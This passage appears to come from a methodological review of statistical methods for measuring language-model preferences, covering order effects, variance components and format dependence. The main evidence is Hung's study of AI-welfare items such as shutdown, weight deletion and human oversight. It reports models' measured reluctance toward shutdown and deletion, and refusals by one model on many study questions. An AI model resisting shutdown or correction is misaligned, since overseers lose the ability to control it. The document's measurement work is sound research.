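Separate thresholds for each language model have two drawbacks. First, adding 1 to all of a language model's thresholds and 1 to its main effect changes no prediction, so the main effect has to be set to zero, and the ambiguity of response bias remains. Second, preference strength is measured relative to noise, because the residual variance is fixed at 3.29 for every language model. A language model that gives nearly the same rating each time an item is repeated will get widely spaced thresholds and large effects, even if its preferences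 are no stronger in any other sense.

### Paired comparisons

For a forced choice, the natural starting point is a score for each of the two items. Subtracting one full sum of effects from the other gives

$$(I_i - I_j) + (MI_{mi} - MI_{mj}) + (IT_{it} - IT_{jt}) + (MIT_{mit} - MIT_{mjt})$$

The overall mean, the model effect, the template effect and the model-by-template effect are the same for both items in a forced choice, so they cancel. For example, a template that makes every item sound 0.5 better doesn't change the choice. This protects forced choices from general response bias, but it also means that forced choices can't show whether the language model wants either item.

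Adding an order effect and a term for the particular pair gives the full model:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(i\text{ over }j)}{\Pr(j\text{ over }i)} = (u_{mi}-u_{mj}) + (d_{mti}-d_{mtj}) + s\,a_{mt} + c_{mij}$$

The utility $u_{mi}$ combines the item effect and the model-by-item effect, and $d_{mti}$ is how much template t raises or lowers that utility. The sign s is +1 if item i comes first and −1 if it comes second, so $a_{mt}$ measures how strongly model m favors the first option under template t. With only the utilities, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to the Thurstonian model but uses the logistic curve.

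Leaving out the template deviations can make estimates look far more precise than they are. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) fits a utility model to economic choices under several templates. For Qwen 3 14B, the estimate of one parameter was 0.63 with the baseline template and 0.51 with a template that used a compact table, and both standard errors were below 0.01. Each standard error reasonably describes the uncertainty for its own template but understates it for a new one.

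### The order effect

Most studies present each pair in both orders and average the two choice rates. This keeps the order effect from favoring either item, but the average still depends on the size of the effect. Suppose a language model's utility for one item is 1 logit higher than for another, so it would choose that item 73% of the time if order had no effect. If it also favors the first option by 3 logits, it chooses the item 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average is 55%, which corresponds to a utility difference of only 0.20 logits. Two language models with the same preferences but order effects of different sizes would therefore appear to have preferences of different strength.

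Some researchers instead discard answers that change with the order. For one of the main tests in its study of country preferences, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* kept only the roughly 80% of trials that were consistent across orders. This errs in the opposite direction, by overstating the utility difference. With one answer in each order, the odds that both answers favor the better item, rather than both favoring the worse one, are the product of the odds in each order. The order effect cancels in that product, but the utility difference counts twice. In the example, the better item would win 88% of the consistent pairs instead of 73%. Including the order effect in the model avoids both errors and uses all the answers.

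The order effect varies too much between language models for a single constant to be enough. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines choices between human-written and LLM-written texts. Across 27 runs, the rate of choosing the first text ranged from 0.109 for GPT-3.5 on film summaries to 0.923 for Llama 3.1 70B on product descriptions. Order decided a median of 40% of the items. When GPT-3.5 judged the same set of film summaries twice in one day, it chose the first text at rates of 0.11 and 0.49. This suggests that the order effect can also change between runs, although two runs are too few to show how often. Won and colleagues left DeepSeek out of their comparison of Korean and English prompts because its answers followed position.

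Swapping the order of two options labeled A and B also swaps their labels, so the order effect usually mixes a preference for the first position with a preference for a letter. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* separates the two preferences by giving the options random identifiers.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* also reports that position matters mainly when two options are close in utility. An order effect that is constant on the logit scale could produce this pattern, since adding 1 logit moves a choice rate of 0.50 to 0.73 but a rate of 0.95 only to 0.98. Researchers need an order-by-pair term to find out whether the effect varies across pairs.

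### Choices that no single ranking explains

The model so far assumes that each item has one utility for a given language model and template. Suppose the language model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 73% of the time. No set of utilities can reproduce these rates, but adding a pair-specific term of 1 for each of the three pairs does so when the utilities are equal. Fifty items form 1,225 pairs but have only 49 independent utility differences, so utilities alone cannot reproduce many possible patterns of choices. Treating the pair terms as random effects lets us estimate their variance and compare it with the variance of the utilities.

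*Multiple latent orderings* finds departures of this kind in seven open-weight LLMs. One of its tasks asks whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly chose to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The paper's general test uses strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if i usually beats j and j usually beats k, then i beats k at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two rates. Violations were larger than sampling noise would explain in nearly all combinations of LLM and task, and they remained significant when the researchers held the template and the order constant.

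This is strong evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, but weaker evidence against the Thurstonian model, in which each item has its own variance. In the Thurstonian model, an item can beat a rival whose utility varies little almost every time, yet beat a slightly weaker rival whose utility varies widely only a little more than half the time, which violates the rule without creating a cycle. A cycle, like the one involving the athlete, contradicts both models.

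The paper proposes a different explanation from pair-specific terms. In its mixture model, each answer comes from one of several rankings, chosen at random, and some answers are pure coin flips:

$$\Pr(i\text{ over }j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{r_k}{2} + (1-r_k)\,\Lambda(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right]$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the weight of ranking k, $r_k$ is its rate of coin flips, $\theta_{ik}$ is item i's score in that ranking, and Λ converts log-odds to a probability. The mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. The researchers suggest that LLMs contain several perspectives, learned from many people with conflicting values. Needing several rankings is not in itself evidence of several value systems, however, because it took the equivalent of 4.86 rankings to describe OLMo 3 7B's answers to a factual question, which US city has more people. For a variance decomposition,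 the pair-specific term is the safer choice because it measures the departures without assuming their cause.

### One stage or two

A one-stage analysis fits the paired-comparison model directly to the individual choices. A two-stage analysis first fits a utility to each item and then decomposes those utilities with the linear model, as if they were observed scores. The fitted utilities contain estimation error, which is absorbed into one or more terms of the linear model.

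How the researcher groups the choices in the first stage determines which variance component includes the estimation error in the utilities. Suppose the true three-way component is 0.20 and the average squared standard error of the utilities is 0.10. With one set of utilities per language model and template, the second stage has no replicates, and the estimated three-way component is 0.30. A third of the apparent dependence on wording is then estimation error, and the researcher may write more templates when more samples would have helped. Pooling all templates to fit one set per language model is worse, because the error is added to the model-by-item component and looks like stable preference.

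Hung avoided both problems by fitting a separate set for each replicate, so independent errors go into the residual, but each fit has few data. The 2,400 forced-choice calls, divided among eight language models and five replicates, leave 60 for each fit, so each of the 15 outcomes appears in about eight choices. In the format where a language model predicts its own choice, each outcome appears in about four. Hung also used a fixed set of pairs, so a language model's unusual preference in one pair can recur in every replicate and enter the interactions instead of the residual.

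Researchers can reduce the problem by subtracting the average squared standard error from the affected component, or by treating the standard errors as known amounts of noise in the second stage, as in a meta-analysis. Neither remedy is exact when the errors are correlated, as they are for utilities fitted from shared comparisons. The one-stage model accounts for this correlation automatically and gives more weight to items with more answers.

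Two-stage fitting is still attractive when a study combines formats. Hung's five formats produced three kinds of score, and a one-stage analysis would need a separate equation for each kind of answer, with shared preference effects linking them. The one-stage model is usually better for studies that use only forced choices. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* released its individual votes as well as its fitted utilities, so other researchers could try both methods on the same data.

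### What standardizing removes

Hung's formats had no common unit, so he standardized the scores within each combination of language model and format to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because every combination then has the same mean, the model, format and model-by-format components are removed, and any zeros reported for them are results of the scaling, not findings. The components that involve items remain: the consensus about items, the model-by-item component, the item-by-format component and the three-way interaction.

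Giving every cell the same standard deviation removes differences in preference strength and magnifies noise in cells where the language model's preferences are weak. Suppose noise has a variance of 0.1 in two cells, while real preferences have a variance of 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. After standardizing, noise makes up 10% of the variance in the first cell and 50% in the second, yet both cells count equally. Noise that differs between replicates goes into the residual. If the noise comes from something that repeats, such as a fixed set of pairs, it can look like a preference that depends on the format.

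A milder option is to divide all scores from a format by one standard deviation calculated across all language models. This puts the formats in similar units while preserving differences in strength between language models. It is less suitable if those differences come mainly from how much of the scale each language model uses.

### Hierarchical Bayesian fitting

Logistic and ordinal mixed models are harder to fit than linear ones because their likelihood has no simple formula. The lme4 function `glmer` approximates the likelihood for yes-or-no data. Bayesian software instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws thousands of plausible sets of parameter values.

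*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) sets out a Bayesian workflow for AI evaluations at the UK AI Security Institute. The researcher specifies a GLMM and its priors, runs several independent MCMC chains, checks that they agree, and compares the model with alternatives by how well each is expected to predict new data. The accompanying Python package, also called *HiBayES*, reads logs from the Inspect evaluation software.

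In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an estimated accuracy of 0.47 on 1,257 coding questions and 0.84 on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all answers would be about 0.78, because it weights reasoning more than five times as heavily as coding. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance was midway between the two accuracies. Preference studies have the same imbalance when some items or templates yield many more valid answers than others.

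On GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents, the LLMs usually passed or failed a given task on every attempt. An ordinary binomial model predicts more mixed results. Luettgau and colleagues therefore used a beta-binomial model, which lets the success probability vary around the value that the other effects predict, and it fitted better. Preference answers can be all-or-nothing too. In the study by Won and colleagues, Opus answered "B" every time on one dilemma. If answers within a cell have a correlation of 0.5, ten of them provide only as much information about the average probability as 1.8 independent answers. A random effect for each combination of language model, item and template serves much the same purpose as the beta-binomial model.

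Priors matter more in a variance decomposition than in an estimate of average accuracy. In the first HiBayES demonstration, the prior for the standard deviation between domains put 95% of its probability below about 0.2 logits. Thousands of answers can outweigh such a prior, but with only a handful of templates whose true standard deviation is 0.5, it could make the estimated template component much too small. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) criticizes HiBayES for using non-informative priors, but this prior is quite informative. The paper also criticizes the framework for not modeling how often each kind of input occurs in real use. This criticism applies to preference data too, since an average over 20 equally weighted templates may not represent the few wordings that people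 use most.

Luettgau and colleagues also treat two LLMs as equivalent if one's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. This can happen just because one LLM has so little data that its interval is wide. Dubois and colleagues describe a better test, in which the analyst chooses in advance a range of differences too small to matter, such as −0.18 to 0.18 logits, and checks whether the whole interval for the difference falls within it. Near a choice rate of 0.50, a difference of 0.18 logits is about 4.5 percentage points.

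### Whole response distributions

All these models summarize a set of answers by a probability or a position on a latent scale. Two prompts can have the same average but produce very different answers. For example, one prompt might always yield a rating of 3, while another yields only 1s and 5s, equally often. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) compares entire distributions with the Wasserstein distance, the average number of scale points by which answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance between the two prompts in this example is 2.

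They gave LLMs personality questionnaires and crossed five personas with five versions each of the persona's wording, the instruction, the question's wording and the option symbols. This produced 3,125 prompts for each LLM and question. The analysis starts with the distance $d_{ab}$ between every pair of prompts and calculates

$$SS_T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a<b} d_{ab}^2, \qquad R_k^2 = \frac{SS_T - SS_W(k)}{SS_T}$$

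$SS_T$ is the total variation among the N prompts. $SS_W(k)$ is the sum of the variation within each group of prompts that share a level of factor k, such as the same instruction. If prompts with the same instruction produce similar distributions, $SS_W$ is small and the instruction's share, $R_k^2$, is large. When the distances are ordinary differences between numbers, $SS_T$ equals the usual sum of squared deviations from the mean, so the method extends analysis of variance to data for which only distances are available.

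The distance-based analysis by Schwager and colleagues requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions, but it gives less information than a mixed model. They calculate a share for each factor separately and leave out interactions, so the shares need not add up to the total that the factors explain together. The shares also describe only the five versions tested, not new ones. Schwager and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer options directly from the LLM. If the distributions were instead estimated from a few replicates, chance differences would increase the distances between them, much as estimation error inflates the variance of fitted utilities.

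For a forced choice between two options, the Wasserstein distance is the difference between two choice rates, so the method reduces to an ordinary analysis of variance on those rates. The method is more useful for ratings. Answers such as "A", "B" and "it depends" have no natural order, so the number of steps between them has no meaning and a researcher would have to choose another distance.

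## How much depends on the elicitation format

Two studies of model preferences reach almost opposite conclusions. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences become more coherent as models get larger. A single set of utilities predicted the larger models' forced choices more accurately, and preference cycles had a probability below 1% in the largest models. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested eight models on six kinds of outcome, such as shutdown, deletion and free time. They found coherent preferences in only five of the 48 combinations of model and outcome (10.4%), and no trade-off in 26.

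Mikaelson and colleagues used an intensity ramp. They instructed the model to maximize its points, then had it pick 1, 2 or 3 and receive that many points. For five of the six outcomes, picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as a period of shutdown, whose severity ranged from 0 to 10. They asked 50 times at each level. To count as coherent, a model's choices had to change substantially as the severity rose, and in the same direction at every step.

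This idea of coherence differs from the one in *Utility Engineering*. A model that ranks all outcomes consistently but never gives up a point to avoid any of them would have coherent utilities and show no trade-off in the points game. It might be following the instruction to maximize points. The same-direction rule is also strict. If a model's true rate of picking 3 fell from 100% to 0% in equal steps of ten percentage points, 50 answers per level would still show at least one step in the wrong direction more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the points at some levels of capability restriction and never took them at others, yet this counted as a weak trade-off because the change was irregular. Mikaelson and colleagues call their own thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

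The two studies also used different models and items, so their results don't show how much of the disagreement comes from the format. Measuring this requires putting the same items to the same models in several formats, which Hung did in August 2026.

### Fifteen items in five formats

Hung's 15 items all bear on the possible welfare of an AI system. They include shutdown, deletion of the model's weights (the numbers that define a trained model), memory across conversations, human oversight and criticism. He put them to eight models in five formats:

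| Format | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks one of two outcomes | Thurstonian utility |
| Self-prediction | Predicts which of two outcomes it would pick | Thurstonian utility |
| Numerical ramp | Plays the points game, with severity given as a number | Level at which it stops taking the points |
| Verbal ramp | Plays the points game, with severity described in words | Level at which it stops taking the points |
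| Exchange rate | States how much of one outcome is worth another | Logarithm of the rate |

The forced-choice wording came from Mazeika and colleagues and the numerical ramp from Mikaelson and colleagues. In every format, a higher score was supposed to mean that the model was more willing to accept the outcome. With five replicates, the design required 3,000 scores from 11,400 calls. Standardizing the scores left only the components that involve items.

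In all, 158 of the scores (5.3%) could not be calculated. Five models had no missing scores, but Hermes, a version of Llama 3.1 70B with different post-training, was missing 30.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 was missing 10.4%. Hermes often ran past the length limit. Claude refused 18.4% of the questions, and every exchange rate it gave was zero, so it had no profile in the exchange-rate format. Refusals and unusable answers also varied by format, with 71.9% of exchange-rate answers usable compared with 92.3% for the verbal ramp.

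Because of these gaps, Hung dropped Hermes, Claude and Llama, so the main results cover GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The gaps also spoiled a planned comparison between Hermes and Llama, which share the same base weights. Their profiles correlated at only 0.05, but Hermes gave so few usable answers that noise alone could explain the low correlation.

### Where the 87.6% comes from

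For the five remaining models, Hung estimated these components:

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Model-by-item | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Item-by-format | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model-by-item-by-format | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Residual | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

Hung's measure of format dependence is the three-way component divided by the sum of the three-way and model-by-item components:

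$$\frac{0.1963}{0.1963+0.0279} = 0.876$$

So 87.6% of the repeatable differences between models in how they order the items change with the format. The ratio leaves out everything the models have in common, so it doesn't mean that 87.6% of a model's preferences come from the format.

The largest component apart from the residual is item-by-format, which means that changing the format reorders the items in a similar way for all five models. The models also share a consensus that persists across formats, which matters for anyone who wants to know what a particular model prefers. With five formats and five replicates, the generalizability coefficient is about 0.65 for a model's own ranking, which includes that consensus, but only 0.348 for how the model's ranking differs from the others.

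The ratio of 87.6% can also be high because the models are alike, and small differences between models are hard to measure in any format. If all five had identical preferences, the true model-by-item component would be zero, and any format effect specific to a model would produce a ratio of 100%. The five models' average profiles are similar, with correlations from 0.62 to 0.95. Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' utilities become more similar as the models get larger.

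Some apparent format dependence would arise even if the format made no difference, because the scoring methods are not equally precise. Hung therefore simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had one preference profile that determined its answers in all five formats. The estimated format dependence averaged 0.278, with a 95th percentile of 0.365 and a maximum of 0.442. The observed value of 0.876 is far above that maximum, so the scoring methods alone are a poor explanation. This comparison is fair only if the simulated models differ from each other about as much as the real ones do. If they differ more, the simulated estimates are too low.

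### The projection to 38 formats

Hung used the same components to project how the coefficient for a model's distinctive profile would change with more formats or replicates:

| Formats | 1 replicate | 5 replicates | 10 replicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.096 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.096 | 0.176 | 0.196 |
| 5 | 0.210 | 0.348 | 0.378 |
| 10 | 0.347 | 0.516 | 0.549 |
| 20 | 0.516 | 0.681 | 0.709 |
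| 40 | 0.680 | 0.810 | 0.830 |

Doubling the replicates in the actual design raises the coefficient from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the formats raises it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would require about 38 formats with five replicates each, or 29 with unlimited replicates.

Hung presents 0.051 as the figure for the single-format designs of earlier studies. This is too low, because it assumes one replicate, and those studies repeated their questions many times. The figure for one format is 0.109 with ten replicates and would reach 0.124 with unlimited replicates, which is still very low.

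The projection of 38 formats is very uncertain. If the effects are normally distributed, Hung's components imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.58 for the coefficient of 0.348. The number of formats needed for 0.80 could therefore range from about 15 to several hundred. The corresponding interval for format dependence is about 0.73 to 0.99. The data support the conclusion that format dependence is high, but they are too imprecise to determine how many formats a researcher should build.

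### Differences between items

Hung also analyzed each item separately to see whether differences between models on that item persisted across formats. The coefficient was highest for human oversight, at 0.894, followed by criticism at 0.769 and the properties of a successor model at 0.746. It was only 0.305 for shutdown, and it was zero for weight deletion, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing interaction, and memory across conversations.

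All five models could strongly oppose having their weights deleted, and the coefficient would still be zero if none consistently opposed it more than the others. The zeros therefore don't show that the models are indifferent, but they do undermine claims that one model minds deletion more than another.

Five models are too few to support Hung's conclusion that human oversight is the only item for which another format would reproduce the result. The 95% interval is about 0.60 to 0.99 for oversight and zero to about 0.92 for shutdown, so the two overlap widely. The oversight estimate is also likely to be too high, because it is the highest of 15 uncertain estimates.

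### Are formats exchangeable?

Hung treats the five formats as random. By Shavelson and Webb's test, this is justified if the researcher would be willing to exchange the conditions in the study for others that were left out, even if the conditions weren't literally sampled at random. Two paraphrases of a question usually pass this test, but a forced choice and a points game may not. The forced choice measures which of two outcomes the model prefers, while the points game tests whether the model will give up a point it was instructed to collect in order to avoid an outcome. A model could consistently rank shutdown below criticism and still accept either for one more point. Its scores would then differ between the formats even though neither format was wrong.

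Researchers who take this view should treat the formats as fixed. Shavelson and Webb discuss a study that observed teachers in reading and math lessons. An average over the two subjects may suit a principal who cares about teaching in general, but it can hide real differences in how someone teaches each subject. They recommend reporting results for each subject as well as the average. Treating a facet as fixed also raises the coefficient, as it did for the templates in the worked example. For this reason, *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), which studies automated essay scoring, describes its coefficients for random writing tasks as lower bounds on those for fixed tasks.

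In Hung's data, treating the formats as fixed raises the coefficient from 0.348 to about 0.84 for the average over these five formats. For a single format with five replicates, it is about 0.77. So what distinguishes a model's answers is fairly repeatable as long as the format stays the same. Hung's results therefore don't contradict Mazeika and colleagues, who measured coherence within forced choice and whose robustness checks changed the wording, option labels, language and surrounding text, but not the format.

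Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, which is evidence that a model's own ranking carries over to free answers. It provides little evidence about whether the differences between models carry over, because the models may all favor the same painting.

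Treating every format as a measure of something different, however, makes a preference claim almost impossible to refute, because any conflicting result could reflect a different kind of preference. A researcher who takes this position should show what each format measures, for example by testing which one best predicts the model's actions. Hung planned a behavioral task that might have helped but did not build it. People who use these results also often want a general claim. Someone who reads that a model would rather not lose its memory will probably assume that this holds for any reasonable way of asking.

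Changing only the permitted answers can also alter the conclusions. *Mind the Gap* compared models' rankings of 16 values in direct questions with the rankings implied by their choices in concrete dilemmas. When the direct questions also allowed "equal" and "it depends", the rank correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the dilemmas allowed those answers as well, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below. The rankings left out neutral answers, so the drop may partly reflect how few decisive answers remained.

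The format affected whether more capable models appeared more consistent. Across 16 models, the rank correlation between capability and consistency was 0.58 when only the direct questions allowed neutral answers, −0.20 when neither part did, and −0.04 when both did. This result is a reason to check whether other trends with scale also depend on the format, although it concerns consistency between values and choices rather than coherence within forced choice.

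*PriceBench* (2026), a test of how AI booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, found less dependence on format. Its order of models was similar in every format variant, with a rank correlation of at least 0.60 with the baseline and at least 0.89 in the three variants that asked for a single letter. The format mostly changed the strength of a model's preferences and had little effect on their direction. However, moving from two options to five is a smaller change than moving from a forced choice to a points game. Price sensitivity is also a single trait, while Hung compared profiles over 15 items. The two results are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that closely related formats may be exchangeable even if not all formats are.

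### Formats that overlap or fail

Hung's five formats are not independent of one another. Across the 15 items, forced choice and self-prediction had a correlation of 0.99, and the two ramps had a correlation of 0.86. Forced choice did not agree with either ramp, with correlations of 0.01 for the numerical ramp and −0.29 for the verbal ramp. Hung calculated these correlations from profiles averaged over all eight models, so they describe the ordering the models share and don't show whether the formats agree about how each model differs from the others.

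The overlap probably makes format dependence look lower than it is. In a balanced design, the model-by-item component is the covariance of the models' distinctive profiles between two formats, averaged over all pairs of formats. If the two closely related pairs among the five formats each had a covariance of 0.14 and the other eight pairs had none, the average would be 0.028, almost exactly what Hung found. So the data are consistent with no agreement between different families of formats. The projection to 38 formats has the same weakness, because adding more versions of forced choice would help much less than adding new kinds of question.

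Hung may also have scored the verbal ramp partly in the wrong direction. Both negative correlations between formats involve this ramp, and Hung had to write its wording for favorable outcomes himself. He checked the direction of every score beforehand but can't completely rule out an error. A reversal of the whole format seems unlikely, since correcting it would turn the 0.86 correlation between the ramps into −0.86. An error limited to the favorable outcomes is more plausible, but it would not explain why forced choice also has no correlation with the numerical ramp.

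The exchange-rate format has a more definite problem. Claude's profile was dropped because of its answers of zero, but Gemini's was kept even though 96% of its answers were also zero. Gemini received about 300 of these questions, so its profile in this format depends on roughly a dozen nonzero answers. Standardizing then gave that profile the same variance as the others.

Formats may disagree because one of them doesn't work for a particular model. Alexander and Kling (2026) show this in *Validity Without Ground Truth* with a survey about the value of cleaner water. They asked models to advise a household whether to vote for a policy that would raise its taxes. At a household income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes every time, even at $3,000 a year. But when asked for the most that a household earning $100,000 should pay, it gave median answers from $575 to $1,650. GPT-4o mini showed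 the same contradiction, voting yes 87% of the time at $3,000 but giving median maximums from $400 to $1,200.

Haiku's votes did not change with the price, so they can't be used to estimate how much it thinks the policy is worth. A tendency to vote yes could explain them, and Alexander and Kling did not swap the order of the two answers to check. The open-ended format was not clearly better, because letting Haiku reason before answering multiplied its figures by 2.8. It is sensible to check first that the answers in each format respond to something that should matter, such as the price, because otherwise a faulty format will look like a preference that depends on the format.

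### What the leave-one-out results can answer

Hung repeated the calculation without each format in turn, and format dependence ranged from 0.813 to 0.934. Leaving out each model in turn gave values from 0.784 to 0.925. The lowest value, 0.777, came from removing four items for which the verbal ramp described something other than intensity, such as a delay or a number of copies. So neither the verbal ramp's possible scoring error nor Gemini's zeros can explain the main result on its own. Hung warns against applying the simulated range to designs of a different size, which includes these smaller ones, but all the estimates are so far above 0.442 that this probably makes little difference.

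The reruns reuse most of the same data, so they can't show what would happen with new models or new kinds of format. None of them brings Claude, Hermes and Llama back together. Removing forced choice still leaves its near-duplicate, self-prediction, in the analysis. The reruns also can't settle whether the formats are exchangeable, because that depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

The original disagreement is also still unresolved. Hung planned to calculate Mikaelson and colleagues' coherence rate for the eight models in his study and collected the answers needed, but did not finish the analysis. Comparing that rate with the coherence of the forced choices, for the same models and items, would show whether the difference in format alone produces the disagreement.

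## Effects of prompt wording and language

Hung's study varied the kind of question. Most preference studies use only one kind and vary something smaller, such as the phrasing of the instruction, the symbols beside the options, or the language. Published estimates of the share of variance these effects explain range from under 1% to more than a third, partly because researchers count very different changes as a change of prompt.

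### How different the prompts are

Haase and colleagues asked 12 LLMs for uses of a plastic bottle. They wrote ten prompts, collected 100 answers for each combination of LLM and prompt, and used an automated scorer to rate how original the ideas were. The variance divided as follows:

| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| LLM | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| LLM-by-prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
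| Repeated answers to the same prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The 36% share reflects more than the effect of rewording a question, because five of the ten prompts use deliberate strategies, such as telling the LLM that it is the most creative person on the planet. Only four are minor variations on the baseline. The published means and standard deviations for the baseline and those four variations imply that the prompt accounts for about 10% of the variance. The prompt variance for these five prompts is about a seventh of its value for all ten.

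Even 10% may be too high for pure rewording, because the prompt labeled "phrasing change" also asks for ideas that "go beyond typical uses". Its responses had the highest average originality of the five prompts, 3.63 compared with 3.49 for the baseline and 3.48 for a version full of typing errors. The prompt share therefore depends on the prompts as much as on the LLMs, and a preference study that uses only paraphrases should not plan its design around the 36% figure.

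Paraphrases of a single question can also differ systematically. Blumer and colleagues had an LLM sort their 50 templates by the kind of verbs and nouns they contained. Templates with decisive or judgmental words produced a stronger preference for the option listed first than templates with aesthetic or psychological words. If that pattern holds elsewhere, researchers could include word type as a fixed effect and treat only the remaining differences between templates as random.

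### Instructions and option symbols

A wording effect is easier to judge next to the effect that a study aims to measure. Schwager and colleagues made this comparison for personality questionnaires. The five personas in their design should change the answers, while the different versions of the persona's wording, the instruction, the question's wording and the option symbols should not. They define the artefact share as

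$$\text{artefact share} = \frac{\sum_{k\in A} R_k^2}{\sum_{k\in A} R_k^2 + R_{\text{persona}}^2}$$

A is the set of four components that should make no difference, and each R² is the share of variation that one component explains. An artefact share above 50% means that these four components together explain more variation than the personas do.

The researchers tested 13 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, mainly on the 44 questions of the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality test. The personas had almost no effect on the answers in the smallest models. Their effect grew with model size, but many questions had an artefact share above 50%, including some at 14 billion parameters. In most of the models, changing the instruction or the option symbols (from 1–5 to A–E, for example) shifted the answers more than paraphrasing the question or the persona did. Prompts with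 the same persona and question produced answer distributions that were between 0.5 and 1.05 points apart on average on the five-point scale.

The artefact share compares the sum of four components with the persona component alone, so it can exceed 50% even when the persona has the largest single effect. If each of the four explains 6% of the variation and the persona explains 20%, the artefact share is 24/44, or 55%. The share also depends on the choice of personas. One of the five is a 28-year-old who likes photography, yoga and late-night coding, which gives little indication of how talkative that person is. Schwager and colleagues accept that such descriptions may be too weak. Personas with sharply different personalities would lower the artefact share without making the models less sensitive to wording.

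The researchers attribute a large unexplained part of the variation to interactions between components. It can't be sampling noise, because they read the answer probabilities directly from the models. The instructions are one likely source. In one instruction, the researchers tell the model to respond in a way that matches its description, and in another, they tell it that it is taking part in a psychological evaluation. The first may give the persona more influence, which would be an instruction-by-persona interaction.

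These results cover only models far smaller than the leading ones. They also depend on the probabilities a model assigns to the option symbols, and Schwager and colleagues cite evidence that these probabilities can disagree with the answer the model writes out. Still, the results suggest that researchers who paraphrase only the question may miss the most influential parts of a template. Varying the instruction and the symbols as well takes little extra effort.

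### Noise and the spread between models

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared noise with the differences between models. They put ten questions from an international values survey, on subjects such as religion, trust and abortion, to 12 models. For each model and question, they calculated the standard deviation of the answers over ten random seeds with one prompt, and again over 30 prompts that combined three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent. They then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

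$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{models}}}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to the question. The ratio had a median of 0.87 and exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 model-question pairs with enough answers.

This ratio is a useful warning, but it adds standard deviations instead of variances, so it is not a variance-components estimate. If the seed and prompt standard deviations are both 0.6 and the models' standard deviation is 1, the ratio is 1.2, but the combined noise has a standard deviation of only √(0.36 + 0.36), or about 0.85. Nguyen and Ahmad describe their sum as a conservative upper bound.

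The way the researchers collected the answers causes further problems. They varied the seed with only one prompt, so they can't tell whether other prompts produce more or less noise. They tested the open-weight models at temperature 1 for the seed figure and temperature 0 for the prompt figure, so the two figures describe different conditions. They used the default temperature throughout for the GPT models, so the answers to the 30 prompts already contain sampling noise, which the ratio counts twice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a seed figure of zero on every question because its interface offers no seed to vary.

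The ratio also counts as noise any shift that all models share. If a combative tone raised every model's answer by one point, the differences between models would stay the same, but every model's prompt standard deviation would rise. Some of this probably happened, since both the friendly and the combative tone moved the models in the same direction on average. Because every model received the same 30 prompts, a crossed analysis of each question could separate the shared effect of a prompt from the model-by-prompt interaction. Only the interaction and sampling noise make comparisons between models under the same prompts less reliable.

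The ratio describes a single answer. Nguyen and Ahmad average each model's position over ten prompts, so the positions they report contain less noise than a ratio above 1 suggests. However, averaging over ten descriptions of the respondent does not remove the effect of tone, which moved Mistral 7B by as much as 2.41 units on their map of cultural values, a shift comparable to the distance between some countries.

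### How scoring can exaggerate prompt effects

Some apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven LLMs on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, when they took the option with the highest likelihood as each open-weight model's answer, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates. When another LLM compared the written answers with the correct ones, it fell to 0.005. The average rank correlation between templates, which measures how consistently they ranked the four open-weight models, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

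On a set of math problems, a rule-based scorer that recognized equivalent expressions gave results as stable as the LLM judge's, so the improvement doesn't require a judge. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring rules that miss correct answers in an unexpected form.

This argument applies most directly to Schwager and colleagues, who used option probabilities instead of written answers. They point out that the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models put less than 2.2% of their probability outside the options, yet still varied by about 0.6 points between equivalent prompts. Badly formatted answers are therefore unlikely to explain the variation in those two models, but their written answers might still be more stable than the probabilities.

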